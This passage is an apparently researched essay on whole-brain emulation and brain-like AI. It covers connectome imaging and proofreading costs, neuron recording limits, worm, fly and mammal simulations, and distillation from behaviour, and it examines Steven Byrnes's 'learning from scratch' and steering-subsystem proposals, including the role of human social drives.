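A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion, so nearly all of the money would go to human labour. The latest software may have changed this, since it makes at most about a tenth as many of the most important errors. Zanichelli and colleagues think it brings the cost of proofreading close to that of imaging, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre.

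The human cubic millimetre came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. The images filled 1,400 terabytes. Software identified roughly 16,000 cells, and the original release included 104 of them that experts had proofread. Proofreading each neuron took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years. Better software could reduce that time, but imaging one human brain in ten years would still take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

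These obstacles are a matter of industrial scale. Dead tissue doesn't move, and nothing in physics prevents researchers from imaging all of it with enough microscopes and time. A more serious limitation is that electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, such as which receptors are at a synapse. Expansion microscopy may help. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can show synapses, and attach coloured labels to particular proteins. One team used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours, at a resolution fine enough to trace neurons. Another labelled more than twenty proteins in a single sample.

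### From wiring to working cells

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one drives another or how each responds to its inputs. The direct way to find out is to record living neurons, but recording has advanced much less than imaging. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. The zebrafish larva comes closest because it is transparent, but the usual method takes about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fish's fastest neurons. In the mouse, tissue scatters light and blurs individual cells deeper than about a millimetre. In humans, surgeons can insert a probe during an operation and record around a hundred neurons for ten or twenty minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will never be able to record a whole human brain cell by cell.

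Anyone building a human emulation would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its shape, its connections and any labelled molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn the relationship between structure and function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. The plan is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how to infer function reliably from structure.

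Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and tracked how the signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. Plans to save effort with the fly assume that unconnected neurons barely affect each other. Only about 0.01 per cent of the possible pairs of fly neurons share a synapse, so if the assumption holds, researchers could skip all but one in ten thousand measurements. The worm results give some reason to doubt it, although worms rely unusually heavily on such chemical signals.

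### Running the model

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for nearly forty years but still have no complete emulation of it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons drive its muscles without receiving any signals back from the body. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, adds those signals, and its simulated worm moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons. Its developers checked five of these against electrical recordings, assigned properties to the rest by type, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. No model yet includes neuropeptides, the slow chemical messengers that shape much of the worm's behaviour, and none reproduces its full range of behaviour.

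Modelling the fly has gone better. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled nearly its whole brain with simple neurons that add up their inputs, gradually lose charge and fire when their charge passes a threshold. They took the connections from FlyWire and used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The only number they had to adjust was the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the model. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They then tested the model on other taste neurons and the circuit for grooming the antennae. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent agreed with experiments on real flies, and the model correctly suggested that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

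This is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can explain a great deal. But the model did well on an easy test. Feeding and grooming are quick responses to simple stimuli, and researchers already knew the circuits well. The model also has no body and no slow chemical processes, its synapses never change, and every neuron is silent until something stimulates it.

Mammal models rely much more on guesswork. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, with connections inferred from many separate experiments. It reproduced the average firing rates of real neurons, but a later study found that it got another electrical measure wrong, and correcting this required changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. The connections in the Blue Brain Project's model of rat cortex, which has 4.2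 million neurons, are also inferred, with synapses placed mostly where branches of neurons came close to each other. Many different settings can produce much the same activity, so a good match doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism.

A Chinese team has run a human-scale model of 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. This suggests that computing power is no longer the main obstacle, at least for simple neurons. However, the team estimated the wiring from magnetic resonance scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, each of which can contain well over a million neurons. The scans don't show which neurons connect, so the model can't hold anyone's memories. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls a human emulation "likely a few decades away".

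### Checking the copy against the person

Researchers have no standard test for an emulation. With an animal, they can hold back some recordings and see whether the model predicts them, put the model in a simulated body and watch how it behaves, or silence the same neuron in the animal and the model and compare the results. They can also repeat the experiment on another animal if they forgot to measure something.

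Scanning a person's brain destroys it, so the builders couldn't settle a disagreement about the emulation's accuracy by testing it against the original. They would have to rely on recordings, interviews and tests from before the scan, and on the opinion of people who knew the person. A friend could say whether the emulation laughed at the right jokes and remembered a holiday. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a match in behaviour can't confirm that the internal mechanisms are the same, and friends would mostly be testing familiar topics. People would want an emulated philosopher to reach the view the original would have reached after a year of thinking about something new, and nobody would know that view to check the emulation against it.

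### Are the brain's signals isolated from the rest of the cell?

If behaviour can't confirm that a copy is right, its builders need another reason to think they have included everything that matters. Robin Hanson, an economist and the author of *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, offers one, which Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Hanson argues that brains exist to process signals, and that evolution has favoured those that do it robustly and efficiently. A brain whose thoughts changed with every shift in temperature or nutrition would work badly. So he expects the physical features that carry signals to be largely isolated from everything else in the cell. Most signals are also spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, which are easy to tell apart from other activity. If engineers can model how each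 cell processes signals, they can model the whole brain by combining the cell models.

Hanson's evidence is that artificial ears and eyes already work. These devices show that engineers can replace some signal-processing tissue without copying its chemistry. But they send their signals to a living brain, which can learn to make sense of an imperfect substitute, and an emulated brain would have no living brain to compensate for its flaws.

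Byrnes's eight examples are cases in which the isolation seems to fail, or in which modellers struggled even with simple circuits. In one, certain neurons in a mother's hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes while her baby suckles. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the milk flow. Physiologists knew what the cells achieved, but took another twenty years after the key experiments to explain how they kept in time, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. In a computer model from 2008, the cells release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches on which neurons normally receive signals, and these chemicals influence neighbouring cells without passing through synapses. A connectome would have shown unconnected cells and no reason for them to fire together. A programmer who needed only the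 effect could have written it in a line of code, as with the crustacean's stomach.

Another example is taste aversion. An animal that eats something unfamiliar and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food in future. It doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within seconds or minutes, or after a few days. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in neurons of the insular cortex. A new taste sets off two molecular changes in these neurons 15 to 30 minutes later. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight, and nausea signals presumably interact with them before they fade. A laboratory that tested one of these neurons on the assumption that its behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would get results that made no sense, because the neuron's response would also depend on what the animal ate five hours earlier.

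Byrnes admits that nobody needs an emulation that avoids bad oysters, but he worries that ordinary thinking may depend on similar processes. He finds a concept easier to use if he last thought about it three hours ago rather than yesterday, and an emulation without this effect might be worse at research. He vaguely remembers a paper that proposed a mechanism but couldn't find it, so this part is a guess.

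Receptors are the most general example. When a chemical signal reaches an ionotropic receptor, a channel opens at once and charged particles flow through it, which is easy to model. A metabotropic receptor instead sets off a chain of reactions inside the cell. These reactions might change how the cell's synapses learn, which of its genes are active or how much of some other messenger it makes, and the effect can last for almost any length of time. To build an emulation from the bottom up, researchers would have to work out these chains for every kind of neuron that has such receptors. The worm, with only 300 neurons, has about 150 metabotropic receptors for neuropeptides alone, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs.

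Byrnes's list also includes the crustacean's stomach circuit and four shorter examples:

- In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three uses its dendrites to send signals.
- Nobody has reproduced all of the worm's behaviour from its neurons.
- Neurons can store information in the cell nucleus by changing which genes are active.
- Star-shaped support cells called astrocytes, which are not neurons, influence the body's daily rhythm through genes whose activity rises and falls over hours.

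Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many peculiar components as it has circuits with distinct functions. If so, copying a brain without understanding it saves no effort, because characterising the components is no less work than understanding the circuits. It would be less work if the brain contained a few standard kinds of cell arranged into many different circuits, as one might expect.

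People who don't know what a part of the brain is for can't tell whether their simulation has left out something important. If the simulation doesn't match the recordings, they won't know whether the cause is a missing molecule, a wrong connection strength or an error in the recordings, and even if it does match, they won't know whether the match is close enough. For example, if an emulated philosopher gave up on difficult objections sooner than her colleagues remember, she might be tired of the subject, or her builders might have left out a process that sustains attention over an afternoon. Without an account of how attention works, they might never find out which.

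Byrnes's examples are compatible with Hanson's view, since Hanson allows up to a thousand years for people to learn how individual brain cells process signals, which could include the roles of oxytocin and metabotropic receptors. But the examples do count against the hope that a model of spikes and synapses will be nearly enough. The fly model supports Hanson for behaviour that lasts only seconds, while the worm's extra signalling routes support Byrnes. The oxytocin and astrocyte examples come from the hypothalamus, which controls hormones and bodily rhythms, and Byrnes thinks human learning happens mainly in and around synapses. The parts of the brain that do most of the reasoning might therefore be easier to copy than his list suggests, though nobody can be sure of that before understanding them.

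### An emulation that cannot learn

Suppose a team reproduced the wiring, the connection strengths and the fast electrical activity correctly, but left out everything slower. The emulated person would start with all her memories and opinions, because these are stored mainly in the connections. She could follow a sentence, since the activity that represents its beginning would still be circulating when she reached the end. She might answer questions and make jokes that her friends would recognise as hers. She could be hard to tell from the original for some seconds or minutes.

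An emulation of a person's brain whose synapses never changed would not remember a conversation afterwards. A brain keeps new memories by strengthening some synapses and weakening others, and over longer periods by growing new connections and removing old ones. The emulation's condition would resemble severe amnesia, except that it couldn't pick up new habits or skills either. It would lack slower changes in mood and alertness, which might also make its behaviour drift away from the person's. Nobody has built such an emulation of even a mouse, so we can only guess how long it would keep behaving like the person.

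Being unable to learn would seriously handicap an emulation in philosophy. A philosopher might read an argument that it is manipulative to choose the order in which one presents true facts, and at first think it is obviously wrong. The next day she catches herself doing it to a student and feels uneasy. By the end of the week she has tried two principles, found counterexamples to both and begun to see advertising differently. Each step changes what seems plausible to her at the next, which is the hidden state that Dai thinks an imitation would miss. Nobody reaches a reflective equilibrium without changing their mind, and an emulation that can't learn would keep returning to its first reaction.

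An emulation that runs only briefly before it must be restarted might still be useful. Its owners could collect its first reactions to thousands of imagined cases, restarting it each time, which would give them an unusually complete record of one person's intuitions. They could also let it write notes to read after each restart. Notes can preserve an argument or a conclusion, but they can't easily preserve the way a week's thought changes what someone notices. Before long, reading them would also take up all the time between restarts. The emulation could therefore never learn decision theory well enough to use it with ease.

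For her to learn as she should, the builders would have to get the rules by which her synapses change almost exactly right. A rule that strengthened connections slightly too readily might do little harm in an hour, but could leave her with different convictions after a month of study. These rules are also among the hardest things to measure. An emulation may need good data most for learning over days and years, and hardly any exists. In every animal that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, the longest recordings cover at most about a hundredth of its life. One team followed a few fly neurons for a week, but recorded only thirty seconds in every five minutes, or about fifteen hours in total.

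### Training a network to act like the brain

Some researchers would rather train an artificial neural network to imitate a brain than model its cells. A workshop group called this "lo-fi uploading", according to a commenter under Byrnes's post who described the group's conclusions. A brain's behavior depends on its internal structure, so a large enough record of its inputs and outputs contains indirect information about that structure. A network trained to reproduce the recorded behavior may therefore recover some of the structure. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of training distillation, and they already use it to copy one network into another.

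The commenter proposed starting with a mouse. Engineers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, including some on the mice, and build a detailed simulation of it. They would then train a network to make a simulated mouse behave like the real ones. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans, so that a new scan could help produce a copy of a particular animal. The commenter said that none of this strictly requires neuroscience, although knowledge of the brain would help engineers choose a network that learns from less data.

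Researchers have already carried out parts of the plan. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it predicted the neurons' responses to films it had not seen. The network's shared core, trained on eight mice, also worked for other mice after the researchers retrained only the parts that handled inputs and outputs. It did better than networks trained from scratch on one mouse. This suggests that brains are similar enough for data from many of them to help in emulating one.

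Cowley and colleagues trained a network to reproduce how male flies move and sing as they court females. They silenced 23 types of visual neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and switched off the matching unit in the network when training it on data from those flies. They used no neural recordings in training, yet the activity of the network's units had a correlation of 35 per cent with that of the real cells. The network had therefore learned something about the mechanism from behaviour alone, but far from all of it. The method also depended on silencing neurons, which researchers cannot do so selectively in people.

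Neural activity is harder to predict over longer periods. Simeon and colleagues combined recordings from 284 worms and trained networks to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions held up for about 20 seconds. If extra data kept helping at the same rate, reaching about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. A similar project trained a network to predict the activity of about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish. On a task left out of the training, its predictions were more accurate for the next moment than for later ones.

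Distillation answers one of Byrnes's objections. Engineers don't have to decide which molecules matter, because any process that affects behaviour will leave some trace in a long enough record. They can also test the network on recordings they held back from training. If it does well, it will probably behave like the original in similar conditions.

It doesn't answer Dai's objection to imitation, that a copy may match the record and still answer new questions differently from the original. With people this would be a constant problem. Researchers can record so few human neurons that the network would have to learn mainly from speech, writing and other behaviour, and the result would be closer to the diary than to an emulation. Where the record was thin, training would fill the gap with anything that fit the data, which might also change the copy's values. A scan could narrow the possibilities,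 but the engineers would first have to learn how scans relate to behaviour. For that they would need many people who agreed to be observed for years and to have their brains sectioned after death. Even then, they would be testing the copy on the kinds of question its original had already faced.

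## How much of the brain's algorithms must be understood, and how much is?

A brain-like AI needs no record of any one person, but its builders have to know what program to write. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes compares the knowledge they need to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a type of artificial neural network that recognises images. An engineer can write the training program for a ConvNet without knowing what most of the units in the trained network respond to. The short program produces a huge network that is hard to interpret. Byrnes thinks the brain is similar, so builders would need its learning program, and the machine could learn the rest.

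A decent high-level understanding of the brain would then cover:

- the rules by which connections change with experience,
- the rules that turn present input and past learning into thoughts and actions,
- the large-scale wiring, meaning which areas connect to which and where the inputs and rewards arrive,
- settings such as how fast each area learns, and at what age,
- the innate drives, including whatever draws a child's attention to some things and not others.

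It would leave out the position and chemistry of individual neurons, and everything that a particular person has learned.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's case depends on dividing the brain into two parts. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that the output of these areas is no more useful to the animal than random output until they have learned something. An artificial network that starts with random connection strengths learns from scratch in this sense, and so does an empty flash drive, which is useless until someone saves a file on it.

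He means the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions) and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum about another 10. Byrnes put the total at 96 per cent in an earlier version of the essay, but lowered it after deciding that he had overstated his claims about two deeper structures, the thalamus and the pallidum.

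A brain area can learn from scratch and still have a great deal of innate structure. If 50,000 patches of cortex each ran a different learning algorithm, they would all count as learning from scratch, although Byrnes doubts that the cortex is like that. Learning from scratch can also produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge a good song but not to sing one. It tries out sounds, keeps the ones it judges good, and ends up with the song typical of its species.

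The hypothalamus and brainstem, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, work from birth. Their genetic instructions are numerous and specific, such as which muscles to contract in order to vomit, when to get goosebumps, and which tastes to treat as good. Some circuits in the steering subsystem control behavior directly. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away. Other circuits send signals that train the learning areas. A human and a squirrel could therefore have similar learning algorithms and still learn very different things, because the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

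The division would explain why the brain processes sight twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise a dark shape expanding overhead, but which neurons come to represent that shape depends on the mouse's experience, so genes cannot connect them to an escape circuit in advance. Genes can connect a detector in the colliculus to that circuit, because they also determine where the detector is. Byrnes concludes more generally that the steering subsystem has no direct access to anything a person knows only through learning, such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

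Byrnes also notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of the human brain, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's, 51 per cent of a chicken's and 22 per cent of a frog's. He infers that flexible intelligence needs a very large learning system. The figures fit that idea, but they don't show that the tissue starts out useless, since a large telencephalon full of innate skills would give the same percentages.

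### How the parts work together

According to Byrnes's 2022 summary, the result has much in common with "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning", in which an actor chooses what to do, a critic estimates how well things will turn out, and both use a learned model of the world. In the brain's version, the critic would produce several estimates at once instead of a single overall score.

For example, suppose a three-year-old wants a toy that her brother is holding. Her cortex constantly predicts what she is about to see, hear and feel, and its connections change when a prediction turns out wrong. By now it correctly predicts that the toy will move if she pulls it. Her value estimates, which reflect how similar actions turned out before, favour grabbing it. She grabs the toy and her brother screams. Her brainstem has its own circuits for sound and may treat a scream as unpleasant without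 any learning. It sends a negative reward signal, and the estimated value of grabbing falls.

Attention affects what she learns. Signals from the brainstem draw her attention to her brother's face and voice, so her cortex learns about him and not about the carpet. Chemical signals such as acetylcholine can also change how strongly an area of cortex learns at that moment. Her hippocampus stores the episode, which she can recall the next time she wants something of his. After hundreds of quarrels, her cortex has learned what they have in common, and she no longer needs to remember any one of them. At ten, she has a concept of unfairness, and an unevenly divided cake strikes her as wrong before anyone complains.

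If Byrnes is right, the builders of a brain-like AI would have to write the algorithms for prediction, value, reward, attention and memory, but not the concept of unfairness. This example simplifies the science. In particular, nobody knows whether an innate dislike of screams has much to do with how children come to care about fairness.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adopts the same division. In its account, the learning part models the world, generates plans and predicts how well they will work. Its author takes this picture from Byrnes, so the article shows that the idea is spreading but does not independently confirm it.

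### Does every useful circuit have a simple purpose?

A programmer can reproduce the rhythm of the crustacean's stomach circuit without knowing how its thirty neurons produce it. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* extends this to anything useful that a brain does. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit helps an animal, there should be an explanation of how it helps in terms of those regularities, and a programmer with that explanation can write code that does the same thing. Learning sequences, for example, helps because events that have happened in a certain order tend to happen in that order again. If every sequence became less likely once it had occurred, what the cortex learned would mislead the animal.

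Byrnes concludes that human intelligence should be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm. To understand the worm completely, researchers would have to find out what, if anything, every property of every neuron is for. A property might be a side effect, or it might save the worm's life in a situation that comes up once in five generations. To understand human intelligence, researchers only have to explain known achievements, such as holding a conversation or inventing a machine, and can ignore everything that doesn't contribute to them.

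This works well for achievements that people can recognise. To copy only the useful part of what a circuit does, builders have to know what the circuit is useful for. They can tell whether a system holds a conversation, but they are much less able to tell whether it does good philosophy, so they might leave out something that philosophers depend on and never notice.

The argument is also weaker for drives than for learning. Byrnes can imagine an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499. Evolution would have kept it because it did slightly more good than harm, but it would have no simple specification to copy. If human sympathy is like this, a programmer who writes a simple version of it will not reproduce it.

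Evolution might also have produced a learning algorithm too messy to understand. Byrnes doubts this because people have used the algorithm to discover quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors dealt with. He finds it hard to see how a collection of special tricks could do that, but an algorithm could do it if it were built on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. This is a good argument that the algorithm is general, but a general algorithm can still be long. A 2016 study distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex, and each might have its own settings. Byrnes replies that builders could copy those details from the neuroscience literature, and that much of the detail is probably dispensable, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and people can hold down a job without a cerebellum. Even if those details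 are dispensable for general intelligence, nobody has tested which of them a person could lose and still have ordinary moral intuitions.

### How large is the brain's innate design?

Byrnes's second reason to expect the task to be manageable is the small number of human genes, from which he derives his limit of hundreds or low thousands of functional components. He doesn't give the arithmetic, but he may have reasoned roughly as follows. If each component needed ten genes to itself, 20,000 genes would be enough for 2,000 components, with none left for the rest of the body.

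But genes don't divide up so neatly. Most do several jobs, and cells differ mainly in which combination of genes is active. Twenty genes, each either on or off, would be enough to distinguish about a million cell types. So the number of genes doesn't strictly limit the number of components. The amount of information in the genome sets a firmer limit, which is easy to calculate.

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Recording only a rough strength for each, at four bits per synapse, and not which neurons it joins, would take 50 terabytes, more than 60,000 times the size of the genome. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from experience, chance or simple rules of growth that the body applies repeatedly,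 rather than from a gene-by-gene specification.

The genome is too small to specify individually even the connections of the cerebellum's granule cells. There are about 50 billion of these tiny neurons, more than half the neurons in the brain. If the entire genome did nothing except specify their connections, it could devote about an eighth of a bit to each cell, while choosing between just two possible inputs takes a whole bit.

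A 750-megabyte limit still allows a very complex design. If the genome contained only a design for 1,000 brain components, each description could be as long as a substantial novel. It could also describe 50,000 components in 15 kilobytes each, or several pages of dense code. The calculation shows that the innate design is compact compared with an adult brain, but it doesn't confirm Byrnes's estimate of hundreds or low thousands of parts.

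A compact design can also be hard to work out. Byrnes himself gives the example of an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson designed in 1996, using simulated evolution on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for what it did. It ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, it did not use all its transistors as on-off switches, and parts of it seemed to influence one another through stray electrical effects. Thompson's paper didn't try to explain how it worked. A complete list of the circuit's parts would fit on a page, but someone who had the list would still have to do most of the work of understanding the circuit.

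### Newborns and random wiring

If the learning areas are useless until they have learned something, then anything useful that a newborn does must come from the hypothalamus, the brainstem or learning in the womb. Some specialists think this is roughly what happens. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. They also argue that much of the literature on early childhood wrongly credits the cortex with what the brainstem does.

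Experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. For decades researchers have disagreed about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may be responding to anything interesting. Older infants have had time to learn, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds. Even when a baby clearly does something useful without having learned it, experimenters have to find out which part of the brain is responsible.

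Another argument starts from the uniformity of the cortex. Its areas handle vision, movement, language and planning, yet they look broadly alike, and the differences between them are often gradual. Byrnes thinks these areas could learn their different functions, much as the same artificial network design can learn to produce text, images or music depending on its training data. He can't see how else areas with nearly the same algorithm could do such different things.

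A more specific argument comes from the granule cells, which many neuroscientists think mix incoming signals in a very large number of combinations, a process called pattern separation. Byrnes compares it to forecasting a restaurant's sales by combining local unemployment, grocery prices and other figures in lots of arbitrary ways, then learning which combinations are useful. He thinks that which cell receives which nearby signal is random, because the genome is too small to specify it and the equivalent connections in fruit flies differ between genetically identical individuals. If he is right, the cells that receive the combinations must learn what each one means before they can use it, and evolution could not have set up those cells in advance.

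The argument from size is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out orderly wiring, because a short rule can generate an orderly pattern of any size. The evidence from fruit flies is stronger, but it may not apply to other animals.

Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from his own experience with the idea, not from any of this. For years he has assumed that these areas learn from scratch and tried to explain facts from neuroscience and psychology on that basis, and he keeps finding explanations that satisfy him. If the assumption were wrong, he would have expected to get stuck. This is weak evidence for anyone else, since a resourceful theorist can often find satisfying explanations based on a false theory.

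Neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and few discuss it in these terms. Byrnes thinks Randall O'Reilly and others who model the brain with simple connected units would probably agree with him. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably disagree, because they think evolution equipped the mind with many specialised modules. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of an AI model. On this view, a baby's cortex already has useful abilities, and experience only refines them.

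### Innate structure in the cortex

A commenter with a detailed knowledge of the cortex pointed out to Byrnes that its areas differ in how they develop as well as in thickness, and doubted that more than a few people believe the cortex is literally uniform. Byrnes agreed that areas differ but regards most of the differences as different settings of one algorithm. He noted that even Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and author known for promoting the idea of a common cortical algorithm, accepts that it varies.

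The commenter then asked why evolution would not give the cortex a head start. Edges have been visible for as long as there have been eyes, so it would make sense for animals to be born with neurons that detect them. Byrnes answered that random mixing of inputs would make this impossible. The commenter accepted that for the cerebellum and fruit flies but not for the cortex, where neighbouring cells in an input layer tend to respond to similar things and their connections to the next layer follow a pattern. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids experimenters kept shut from birth.

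Byrnes asked whether this was still true if there had been no retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open and could serve as practice data. The commenter replied that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice with a mutation that makes the waves less orderly cannot follow moving stripes. This supports Byrnes's view, because it suggests that the cortex needs activity to develop properly. But the waves are themselves a product of evolution. If the body generates its own training data before birth, builders who want a human-like visual system may have to copy that data as well as the learning algorithm.

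The two also disagreed about whether learning everything from scratch is practical. The commenter pointed out that engineers invented ConvNets because networks without built-in assumptions were bad at recognising images. Byrnes answered that a ConvNet also starts with random connection strengths, and that its architecture provides the built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. The commenter accepted this but wondered what difference it makes, since an innate architecture or learning rule can shape the connections almost as soon as learning begins.

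The amount of knowledge evolution put into the brain matters to a builder, and so does whether people can discover it. It makes little difference whether that knowledge is in the wiring, the learning rule or the starting connection strengths. The commenter came to think that a program that learned from scratch might end up functionally very similar to a brain, and that whatever evolution built into the cortex is probably not strictly necessary. The program would lack some human quirks, which the commenter thought probably don't matter much, but they might matter for philosophy if Carlsmith is right that human ways of extending a concept depend on accidents of human psychology.

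The commenter's most damaging criticism was that Byrnes proposes an abstract system without demonstrating that it can do what a mind does. To defend a theory like this, one could give that demonstration and then find the system's parts in the brain, or one could describe the brain's actual components and show that together they produce a mind. Byrnes has a reason to leave out some of the demonstration. He thinks the details of the brain's learning algorithms would help people build powerful AI much more than they would help make it safe, and he would like researchers to stop looking for them for now. That may be a responsible choice, but it leaves his readers unable to check whether the program would work.

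### Which learning rule does the brain use?

Most artificial networks learn by backpropagation. After each mistake, the training program works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. Real neurons cannot do exactly this. The calculation requires the strengths of the forward connections, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so the neurons sending errors back have no obvious way to get those strengths. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

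Researchers have proposed many mechanisms by which neurons might achieve nearly the same result. The commenter had been sceptical of these proposals but became more sympathetic after reading a paper by neuroscientists and the AI company DeepMind, in which neurons' separate branches and the small cells that inhibit them help to carry the error. Byrnes admits that he hasn't read the whole literature, but his impression is that learning through several layers of real neurons is complicated at best and may be impossible.

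Learning in a single layer is much easier. It needs only a three-factor rule, in which the change at a synapse depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins and on a third signal, such as an error or reward signal. Byrnes suspects that pattern separation evolved to let the brain manage with single-layer learning. A wide layer of fixed random mixtures partly replaces an extra learning layer, and no error has to pass back through it.

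Builders might not need to settle any of this if only the function of each part matters, since they could then use backpropagation wherever the brain uses something else. That might be good enough for an intelligent machine but still be a problem for a human-like one. Another commenter under the essay on learning from scratch noted that a network given the same experience as a human baby might form different internal circuits if it learned by a different rule. Byrnes expects that code which does the same computations as the cortex would make the same kinds of mistakes in the same situations. But this applies only to code that closely matches the cortex's computations. A system with a substitute learning rule might generalise differently from the same childhood. For example, two systems could both learn from a thousand examples what people call manipulation, and then disagree about a new case.

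### Flourish and the search for efficient learning

The largest recent investment in brain-inspired algorithms aims at lower energy use. Flourish, a company founded by Thomas Reardon, had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation by June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company says that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy to process information as a human brain, and it wants to build models that need far less power than large language models.

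Other companies have tried to save energy by making chips that imitate neurons. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* describes Reardon's approach as translating biological principles into new algorithms and architectures, which could run on existing chips. This is close to what a high-level model of the brain requires. If Flourish found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as the cortex does, it would be a strong candidate for the learning part of a brain-like AI. Investors in Flourish think such an algorithm might exist, but their funding is not evidence that anyone has found one.

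An efficient learner doesn't have to be human-like in other ways, so a company that wants to cut electricity bills has no particular reason to study guilt or sympathy. Hawkins has likewise concentrated on the cortex. Byrnes complains that Hawkins treats the cortex as safe because it has no goals of its own, but says little about how to design the steering system that any working AI would also need.

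### Human social drives

Some drives are probably necessary for intelligence, and Byrnes thinks these may be fairly easy to supply. A system that starts out knowing nothing needs some reason to explore, and AI researchers already know how to reward a program for curiosity. Curiosity alone might lead it to look for patterns in clouds forever, so it probably also needs an inclination to attend to people and language. Human newborns seem to have one. Morton and Johnson argued in 1991 that the brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, and a 2026 paper by Brett Reynolds relates language learning to innate biases in attention. A programmer could approximate a bias towards speech with a speech detector, which is easy to make.

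Byrnes says, however, that nobody knows how the brain implements any of the social drives, which include the innate basis of sympathy, guilt, loyalty, jealousy and the sense of fairness. He thinks an AI could be highly intelligent without them, because some people are. He has known sociopaths who understood science and language well, made elaborate plans and could say what was honourable if asked, but didn't care about it. People with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient who has no amygdala and feels few negative social emotions, also show that general intelligence is compatible with very different social instincts.

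Social drives would be harder to leave out of a machine meant for moral philosophy. Byrnes argues that someone who keeps asking why they should do something must eventually reach something they simply find motivating, and that for ethics the social drives provide it. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026) also traces all human motivation, including kindness, to the hypothalamus and brainstem. If this is right, the builders need the drives roughly as much as they need the learning algorithm, and errors in the drives could give the machine values that people would not share.

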